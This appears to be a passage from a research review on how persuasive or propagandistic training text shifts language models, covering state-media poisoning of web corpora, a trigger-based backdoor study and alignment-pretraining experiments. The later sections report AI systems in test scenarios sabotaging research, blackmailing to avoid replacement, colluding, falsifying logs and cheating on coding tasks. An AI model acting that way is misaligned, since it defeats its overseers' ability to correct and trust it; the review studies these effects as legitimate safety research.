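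## Which features of persuasive writing matter

Geng and colleagues list five ways political scientists have identified to change people's minds: credible information, signs that other people hold or expect the view, appeals to the listener's own values, endorsement by leaders of the listener's group, and stories that show someone else's perspective. These all depend on how a person reacts to the message. Training adjusts a model only to predict the next token, so methods that sway people may have no effect on it, while details that people barely notice may matter.

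### Assertion and description

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, built 1,000 pairs of passages about animals, with each passage roughly 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair share a topic but differ in one of ten features. In one pair that differs in moral vocabulary, for example, one passage mentions a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the other mentions a "protocol" for freeing them.

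For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They did this five times with each of two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 200 training runs.

The test had 50 items, each with two prepared answers. One answer takes the animals' side. The other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for instance by accepting a trade-off. Both use almost the same vocabulary about animals, so a model can't favour one just because it has learned such words. The score for each item is

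preference = mean log p(token of the pro-animal answer) − mean log p(token of the other answer)

For each feature, the table shows the average score after training with it minus the average score after training without it. An effect of 0.19 means a typical token of the pro-animal answer became about 21% more probable relative to a typical token of the other answer.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
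|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluation ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
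| Sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animal welfare to assert a position instead of describing a scene. They note that this partly reverses a finding about people, who tend to be persuaded more by a concrete story that absorbs them than by a direct appeal.

But most of these passages did not make Llama more favourable to animals. Before training, both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 items, with average scores of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Llama's score fell to 0.688 after training on the confident passages and to 0.496 after training on the tentative ones. The largest effect in the table is therefore the difference between these two drops. Passages with moral vocabulary, evaluation or severe harm raised Llama's score to between 0.829 and 0.891. Mistral's score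 mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting point, and only moral vocabulary raised it by much.

The effects of certainty and hedging may also be partly due to style. The confident passages firmly state a factual claim, that sensors have detected an animal, rather than a moral position. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be more declarative and the other answers more concessive. Training on hedged sentences may make a model more likely to give concessive answers on any subject. Training on hedged and unhedged passages about an unrelated subject, such as bus timetables, would show how much of the effect is style.

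The certainty pairs and the hedging pairs also test nearly the same thing, yet Mistral responded clearly to one set and hardly at all to the other. The result may therefore depend heavily on the particular sentences used, and repeating the training on the same 100 passages can't show how much.

The evidence is stronger for moral vocabulary and severe harm, which each had significant effects on both models and raised both above their starting points. But the paired passages for these features differ in more than wording. In one pair, the reason to free the animal is cruelty in one passage and the risk of contamination in the other. In another pair, the animal is bleeding in one passage and resting comfortably in the other.

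In an earlier version of the experiment, Brazilek and Dunn measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the passages with those features also contained more words about animal welfare, and the models had learned those words without changing their stance. The effects almost vanished when the researchers matched the vocabulary of each pair of passages.

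These passages are too short to contain much of an argument, so the experiment tests the effect of how a writer sounds but doesn't show whether the writer's reasons matter.

### A source with a good record

People give more weight to a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect in training. Each "source" was a tag, a random six-character string placed before a statement that gave a famous person an alias. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.

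1. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on tagged definitions and on questions about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, so that xyz, defined as Cleopatra, had been a queen. Definitions with the other tag never did. An alias defined as Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in Britain.
2. They trained the model on new definitions with both tags, this time without any questions.
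3. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The data covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each, and the researchers ran the experiment 20 times with fresh tags and aliases. The model answered questions about new aliases better when they had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first round changed what the model learned from the second. They describe the differences as small but significant.

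The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both sources' statements about equally well. It still used one source's statements more when it answered questions. This is direct evidence that how much a model relies on a text's content doesn't depend only on how well it has learned the words.

A tag's usual reliability could even outweigh evidence about individual definitions. In another version, the tags correctly marked definitions as true or false for only 95% of the aliases. The model then relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the usually unreliable one, even though its training questions showed which definitions were true. When the tags were right only half the time, the model ignored them.

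One exception was a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, where the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two rounds of training. The two-stage result on this test therefore shows only that the model did better with the reliable source than with the unreliable one, possibly because it had mostly learned to discount the unreliable one.

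The cause is uncertain too. One hypothesis is that the first round leaves the model in a state where learning a reliable definition also improves its answers to related questions. In support of this, the weight changes that help with a definition were closer in direction to those that help with its related questions when the definition had the reliable tag. The effect also weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but the model's overall performance fell too.

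*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring how reliable each source must be to explain the training data. The paper credits Berglund and colleagues with finding the effect in 2023.

In a more realistic test, Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise their synthetic documents so that the false claims came from well-known people and institutions, from believable invented ones, or from nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how strongly the trained models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, especially the one that describes the true and false worlds side by side. Those descriptions are themselves highly technical, so matching their vocabulary may have mattered more than sounding authoritative.

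The two results are compatible. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data, the tag was the only clue to which new definitions were true. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model didn't have to choose between sources. A famous name may also add little when thousands of documents already agree. Consistency between the documents and stating the claim more directly both helped substantially, while realism mattered much less.

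A web source could gain influence over a model by helping it predict other text. A newspaper does this when other pages report the same events. The pages that agree with an essay on God are mostly other people's opinions, so they don't provide the same check on its accuracy. A source might therefore gain influence by agreeing with much of the training data, whether or not its claims are true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could benefit in this way.

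### Persuasion in the prompt

Researchers have tested persuasion far more often in prompts than in training, because prompts are easier to study. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* found that unrelated arguments had less effect than relevant ones, sometimes much less. Without arguments, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the chosen side on one of 30 disputed questions. With a paragraph of one-sentence arguments for that side, it agreed on 14. When the paragraph came from a different question in the same field, it again agreed on only one.

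The persuasion technique can also matter. Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7% of the time when the persuader relied on information and 60.8% when it appealed to values. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures ranged from 29.3% for empathy to 15.1% for endorsements by leaders. But the technique made no significant difference to what either model did when it had to choose an action.

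In another test, models read long political texts, both complete and with the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question blanked out. The blanking did not consistently reduce the shift in the models' answers. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of the questions whether the text was complete or missing its 200 most relevant sentences. Unrelated arguments had little effect in the other experiment, perhaps because a few plain sentences reveal little about their author, while a whole book reveals a lot even without its passages on a topic such as gun control. The blanking may also have missed relevant sentences, because it relied on a rough measure of similarity.

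Persuasion could also affect tasks unrelated to the argument. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with AI agents about a controversial subject, such as online privacy, and then gave them a coding or web research task. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Compared with agents that had a neutral conversation first, the persuaded agents spent 56% longer on web research, visited 16% more sites, and finished coding tasks in about half the time.

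The comparison with agents that had no earlier conversation weakens this result.

| Average per task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |

On most measures, the neutral conversation had different results from the other conversations. Agents that changed their minds behaved much like agents that didn't, and more easily persuaded kinds of agent didn't show larger changes in behavior. So the conversation affected how the agents worked, but there is little sign that the new opinion did. The measures covered time, searches and revisions, so they would not show whether a new view on privacy had changed an agent's conclusions about another subject.

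### Why prompts don't settle the question

A model can agree with an argument in its prompt to please the user, or follow the argument as if it were an instruction. If the model saw the argument only in training, it first has to recall it when given the question. Recall can fail badly, as in the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

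A model can also keep track of where a claim in its prompt came from. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, while models trained on a false fact usually presented it as their own knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompts of models they had already trained on it, the models' belief didn't reliably get stronger, and for the least plausible claims it got significantly weaker. Stating an implausible claim openly may give a model a reason to question it.

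Named sources and model size also seem to matter differently in prompts and in training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites evidence that models consistently favor statements from some named sources over others in a prompt, but Slocum and colleagues found that famous names did not make their training documents more effective. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, but Wang and colleagues found no such resistance in larger models when they implanted claims by training. A technique that works in a prompt is therefore worth testing in training, but it may not work there.

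### Learning to argue

Persuasive text also shows how to persuade, and a model may learn that more readily than any of the conclusions. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,000 arguments for 56 mild claims, having first removed every argument written to be deceptive. They then tested the model on 600 other claims. In each test, a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user to accept it. The prompt did not ask for persuasion.

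| Type of claim | Tried to persuade, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial subjects | 78% | 77% |

The training arguments contained no conspiracy theories, so the model can't have learned those conclusions from them. It had learned to take a side and argue for it. When a user said they saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, for example, the original model discussed the merits of both, while the trained model insisted that fresh juice tastes better.

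The model may also have learned to contradict people. Every simulated user doubted the claim, so a model that always disagreed with the user would seem to be promoting conspiracy theories. A test with users who believe the claims would help distinguish contradicting users from promoting conspiracy theories. Chang and colleagues also counted only arguments for a claim, so their figures would not show any increase in arguments against one. They used one model, one dataset and one training run.

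This complicates any test of persuasive writing. A model trained on essays against library fines might argue more forcefully against fines only because it now argues more forcefully about everything. Comparing it with a model trained on essays in favour of fines, as proposed earlier, would show whether this had happened.

### Good arguments and bad ones

If a model can be persuaded in training, a good argument should have more effect than a bad one for the same conclusion. No published experiment appears to vary the soundness of an argument in the training text while keeping its conclusion and length the same.

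*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) reports that the strength of an argument in a prompt affects how often a model moves towards its side. The measure of strength came from a collection of about 30,000 arguments that people had rated for quality. People can rate an unsound argument highly if it is well put, so this measure doesn't isolate soundness. Models don't always move towards the side an argument supports. In a separate part of the study, Llama 3.2's average answer to 62 political statements rose from −0.31 to 0.07, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), when the prompt included arguments *against* the statements.

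The closest training experiment concerns mathematics. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random. In others, every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution:

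share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + Σ p(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. It is important to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions, because the correct solution can be more probable than any single error even when the model has no preference for it. With twelve possible errors, for example, such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04.

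Next-token training gave correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors, but mostly none over errors that followed a pattern. With random errors, correct solutions had a 59.0% share in a model with 86 million weights, but no advantage in smaller models. With a consistent false rule, their share was 48.8%, and they had no advantage at any model size. One false rule of a different kind was at a slight disadvantage, for reasons that Krestnikov couldn't establish.

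If this carried over to arguments, a fallacy that thousands of writers repeat in the same form would do about as well as a sound argument, while one-off errors would do slightly worse. That is a large extrapolation, because the models were tiny by current standards and the wrong solutions usually led to wrong answers, so soundness and conclusion changed together. A large model also has knowledge from earlier training that might help it recognise a bad argument.

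A direct test could extend the library experiment with two sets of essays that differ only in whether the evidence supports the conclusion:

- **Relevant evidence:** "Three branches dropped fines and books came back just as fast, so fines do nothing for returns."
- **Irrelevant evidence:** "Three branches dropped fines and the staff all felt much happier, so fines do nothing for returns."

The experimenter would first check that the untrained model can distinguish the better argument from the worse one when both are in its prompt, since a model that can't detect the flaw wouldn't be expected to respond to it. If the model passes this check, but training on either set of essays changes the library budget it proposes by the same amount, the quality of the argument made no difference in training. If only the first set makes the model less confident that charging for missed bookings would improve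 attendance at the swimming pool, it has probably learned something from the evidence as well as the conclusion.

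## State media as a large-scale case

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the training text themselves or had a model write it. Governments have put far more persuasive writing on the web than any experiment has used, and models were training on it long before anyone studied the effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media from the web into the answers of commercial chatbots. Their *Nature* paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, contains six studies, and they concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that no single one definitively proves their claim.

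### What the models trained on and can recite

Companies don't disclose what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared these documents with two sets of state-coordinated articles. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, one set had 530,694 newspaper articles that the researchers traced to government scripts, and the other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

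The researchers counted how often each five-word sequence appeared in a document and used cosine similarity to compare those counts with the counts for the state articles. Cosine similarity is 0 if two texts share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A document counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or above, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion website.

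About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the collection. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia, but Wikipedia supplies only about 0.04% of the collection. More importantly, the share was far higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or institutions, and it reached 24% for terms connected with the Party's plenary meetings.

The method detects shared wording but not agreement, so some matches may be pages that quote a speech to criticise it. It also misses another effect of state control. If newspapers can't print criticism, even articles without official phrases will be less critical than they would otherwise be.

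The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on such text. Waight and colleagues gave three OpenAI models and two Claude models the first half of phrases typical of state media. The models supplied the second half between 3% and 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text. A completion could differ from the original by nearly 40% of its length and still count as a match.

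This suggests that the models trained on the official wording, though not necessarily on a state website, since other people quote it. A test of memorisation doesn't show that a model's other answers support the claims it can reproduce.

Messing, one of the paper's authors, reran the test on models from 2026 and found much higher rates. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test that gave longer answers more chances to match. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the answer.

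### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To find out whether state media can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta had trained mostly on English text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They used three kinds:

- news articles that followed a government script;
- other news from state-controlled media, on the same topics but without a script;
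- general Chinese web text from CulturaX.

They then post-trained each version in English to follow instructions. The baseline was a copy of Llama 2 with the post-training but no extra pretraining. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and picked the one more favourable to China's government, so a score of 50% would mean the extra pretraining made no difference. The researchers tested each version at ten points, from 6,400 training documents to 64,000.

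After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions about China almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Some answers reversed. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country and that its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

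The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, but it is little evidence of how much they changed. If every answer had become very slightly more favourable, the score could have been close to 100%. If a fifth of the answers had turned into pure propaganda and the rest had not changed, it would have been about 60%, because the unchanged answers would split evenly.

According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, all three kinds of text made the model more favourable to China, including the general web text, so part of the effect did not come from scripts. The general text may have had this effect partly because ordinary Chinese web pages already contain state media and leave out much criticism. The effect of scripted news is therefore how much further it shifted the model than the general text did, which is less than its shift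 from the baseline. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with their neutral replies, which shifted the model almost as much as the beliefs they were studying.

Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on the same topics, which had a larger effect than general web text, so subject matter can't explain the whole result. Comparing scripted news only with web text would leave that possibility open, because scripted articles are mostly about politics and most web pages aren't. A model trained on more political news might give more favourable answers just because it had learned to write about Chinese leaders the way newspapers do.

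Several possible causes remain, and the experiment can't separate them. The scripts may contain more praise, or state it more directly. They may also be more consistent with one another, and Slocum and colleagues found that consistency helps to implant a claim. Because the unscripted news also comes from state-controlled outlets, the gap between the two kinds of news shows only what scripting adds and understates the effect state media as a whole can have.

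The effect was weaker when the researchers asked their questions in English. The English post-training may have contributed to this difference, since it shaped the model's answers in English more directly than its answers in Chinese. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

Waight and colleagues interpret the experiment cautiously, because a model is more influenced by documents it has trained on recently. Every document in the experiment's scripted set was also state media, whereas about one Chinese document in 61 in CulturaX matches state media. In Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, diluting the training data with an equal number of ordinary answers removed most of the shift to the right. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese, so a few thousand articles could change its Chinese answers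 more easily than those of a model trained on a large Chinese corpus. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's political answers, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a commercial model's slant comes from state media.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, made by filling in templates such as "Is LEADER a good leader?" with names including Mao Zedong and Donald Trump.

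Nine people who read both languages compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a newsletter summary of the paper, reports that they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. The second figure makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is simply more positive about every government in Chinese.

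Language models also judged answers from several systems, and they rated the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, according to Fortune (2026).

Researchers' own questions may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 political questions that users had put to ChatGPT in Chinese, along with English translations. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable in Chinese almost 75% of the time, and GPT-4o's around 68%. GPT-4o judged its own answers, and Claude 3 Opus judged Claude 3 Sonnet's. The companion site has since published a repeat of the main audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Model Audit* reports that every commercial model tested still gives more favourable answers in Chinese.

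Asking one model the same question in two languages holds its developer and size constant, but changes more than the amount of state media behind the answer. Developers may do less post-training in Chinese, or a model may infer where the user lives and give an answer that user is likely to favor. Private citizens who write in Chinese may also think better of their government, or be more careful about what they publish. Waight and colleagues' explanation includes the criticism that never gets published as well as scripted news.

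The comparison can also detect an influence only if it is stronger in one language. If training on state media had changed a model's view of China equally in Chinese and English, the two answers would match and the audit would not detect the change. For example, Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English. Its developer works under Chinese law, so later training may have contributed as much to this as web text did.

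The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, which makes it easier to connect a language with one government. Claude 3 Sonnet answered more favourably in the local language than in English 75% of the time for countries with the worst press freedom, and 54% of the time for those with the best. In the 2026 rerun, which covered 38 countries, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

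The correlation is very strong, but Waight and colleagues stress that it can't establish the cause. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online, and developers probably spend less effort on balanced answers in Turkmen than in English. The rerun also left out any question a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's result covers only the questions it answered in both languages.

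The six studies are stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. The Llama experiment shows that training on state media can cause a shift that is strongest in Chinese, and the audits find the same pattern in models that have probably trained on state media. To measure how much of the pattern the matching documents cause, a commercial developer would have to train models with and without them.

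### How far the shift reaches

The Llama experiment clearly shows generalisation beyond completing a slogan, the nearest step on the scale of generalisation distance. A model that answers a new question by calling China a democracy is making a judgement. But official articles contain the same judgement, so the question about autocracy is nearly a paraphrase of the training text. Most of the other questions go no further than the topic of that text. The 37-country study asked about subjects such as elections, political systems and central banks.

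None of the six studies tested unrelated questions, such as whether a city should cap rents or whether adult children should support their parents, so we don't know whether training on state media changes a model's views outside politics. The sports and music experiments suggest it might, since training on a few hundred short answers shifted a model's opinions on distant subjects. Testing the Llama models on such questions would take little work, because they are already trained.

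The questions about other countries come closest to testing for wider change. The near-even average of 52.8% doesn't rule it out, because a model that had adopted Beijing's outlook might describe Russia more favourably and the United States less, and the two shifts could cancel out. Waight and colleagues report that the pattern extends to questions about Russia and North Korea.

The dependence on language is evidence that models do not fully internalise the conclusion, since a conclusion that a model held in general should affect its answers in any language. The author-mixture account predicts some dependence, because a question in Chinese is a clue about who is writing and what they are likely to think.

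The idea that the model keeps different groups of writers apart doesn't explain the spread to other languages as well. Many people who write traditional characters live in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and few Japanese writers repeat Beijing's view of itself. If the model kept these writers apart, we wouldn't expect its answers to shift most in their languages. Waight and colleagues point to the tokens that the languages share, which suggests that part of what the model learned is tied to the characters. Larger models may depend less on shared characters. Grosse and colleagues found that training documents influence answers in other languages much more as models grow, and Llama 2 13B is small by current standards.

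These limitations matter little to a government that wants its own citizens to hear the official line, because those citizens ask about their government in their own language, where the effect is strongest.

### Planting text for models to find

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, but they expect governments to try. One early attempt may be the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of items with the help of AI. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab says in its April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, that the network is almost certainly meant to shape what models tell people.

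Such a page can reach users in two ways. A chatbot with web search may find it and repeat its claims. Earlier investigations by DFRLab, NewsGuard and others found chatbots doing this, and a company can prevent it by blocking the site. A developer may also train a model on the page, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't undo that training.

DFRLab looked for evidence of the second route. It searched for material from several influence operations in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train models. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the openings of known articles to see whether it could continue them.

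| Material | In Common Crawl | Recited by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English pages | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |
| A 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
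| Articles on sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, circulated through Glassbridge | Yes | Almost word for word |

Despite their sharp increase, Pravda pages are a very small share of the archive. A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would be one item in 50,000. Developers also filter and deduplicate the archive before they train on it, which may be why the model couldn't continue the Doppelgänger pages. The Glassbridge articles failed because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts.

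Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so the audit can't show that any model has learned from them. The RT article shows that Russian state media can end up in a model's weights, but DFRLab didn't test whether the model concludes that there were biolabs. DFRLab's statement that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers is a prediction.

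DFRLab also cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion weights. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. No other text on the web would counteract that training, whereas everything else people have written about the war in Ukraine could counteract a false claim about it.

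A direct test would train one model on a recent crawl and another on the same crawl without the Pravda pages. The experimenter would turn off web search and ask both models about the network's claims in new wording, in Russian and English. The experimenter would also ask questions about Russian leaders that the pages never raised, to see whether the pages had influenced more than the model's answers about those claims.

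## Writing about AI conduct, and what later training leaves of it

The web contains a lot of writing about how AI systems behave, from science fiction in which machines turn on their makers to research papers on models that deceive their testers. Developers normally tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant, so a model could treat this writing as a description of itself.

Under the persona account, text about AI should therefore influence the assistant more directly than an essay on God can, much as a model learned to answer in German from descriptions of the fictional chatbot Pangolin.

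Researchers call an AI system aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues other aims, for instance by lying to avoid being shut down. They call it self-fulfilling misalignment when training on text about misaligned AI makes a model misaligned.

Some evidence suggests that the character's name affects how the model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. They suggest that under another name, the model partly leaves the character that safety training shaped and falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in stories.

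### Pretraining with different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch that differed mainly in the amount and kind of writing about AI in their training data. They could afford this because the models were small (6.9 billion weights), so each cost only about $35,000 to train.

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four main versions used:

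- ordinary data;
- the same data with most writing about AI removed;
- ordinary data plus documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action;
- ordinary data plus documents about AIs that choose an aligned action.

The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Language models wrote them as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. Each describes an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it does, and its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

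The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on blog posts, podcasts and other writing about AI safety. For each of these questions, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

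Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AIs. On the textbook questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended beyond the situations in the documents. Training on documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate to 51% on the article questions and left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

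The ordinary model's 45% is hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would score 50%. A model that always chose the first option would also score 50%, since the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. The order of the options also affected the ordinary model's choices more than it affected the other versions' choices. The ordinary model's score may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the task. If so, the fall to 9% is good evidence that the documents taught the model which action to choose, but weaker evidence that ordinary web text had made it misaligned.

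Removing writing about AI lowered the rate to 31%. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many about software, ecology and the military, so the missing stories about bad AIs may not be the only cause of the drop.

### What post-training left

Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained some versions on the added documents only during midtraining, and others only in a final billion tokens after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions.

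| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| None, and most writing about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned AIs, final billion tokens only | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned AIs, final billion tokens only | 1% | 15% |

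After post-training, the advantage of the model trained throughout on text about aligned AIs shrank from 36 points to 22, because the ordinary model improved and this one got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data mostly dealt with harmful user requests, such as those for toxic content, and not with AIs that deceive people or seek power.

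Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse, as expected, when researchers added them late in training. When the researchers included them throughout pretraining, the model ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Perhaps this is because a model that has learned more about bad conduct is easier to train away from it. But the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

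Longer ordinary training may also achieve most of what the added documents do. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on far more text and had a further stage of reinforcement learning. It chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without any of these documents.

The models learned about AI conduct from the documents, but their general character didn't change much. The versions scored almost the same on a questionnaire about five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness. The model trained on aligned AIs scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the effects on such traits. The documents also didn't protect against emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the four main versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned.

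### The same documents in a stronger model

Multiple-choice questions can't show what a model would do in a long conversation or with access to a computer, and the 6.9-billion-weight models were too weak for such tests. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to find out with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models.

The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (around 340 million tokens), and a second copy on the same number of their documents about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through the same reasoning training, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the effect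 of the documents.

The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions, with the one trained on writing about aligned AIs doing best. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also behaved much better overall, which left less room for improvement.

The kind of document a model was trained on mostly made no difference in seven chat-based tests. These included conversations chosen from real ChatGPT traffic because they tend to bring out deception, and questions about difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law. There were two exceptions. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the model trained on documents about *misaligned* AIs did better on the difficult trade-offs.

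Both models did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of what their characters did. Reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents, since scores rose during that training on every chat test except the blackmail scenario.

The researchers also tested the models as agents, carrying out tasks rather than only answering questions. Some tasks gave the model a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems it could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on writing about aligned AIs behaved best in tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst in a test of checking a long document.

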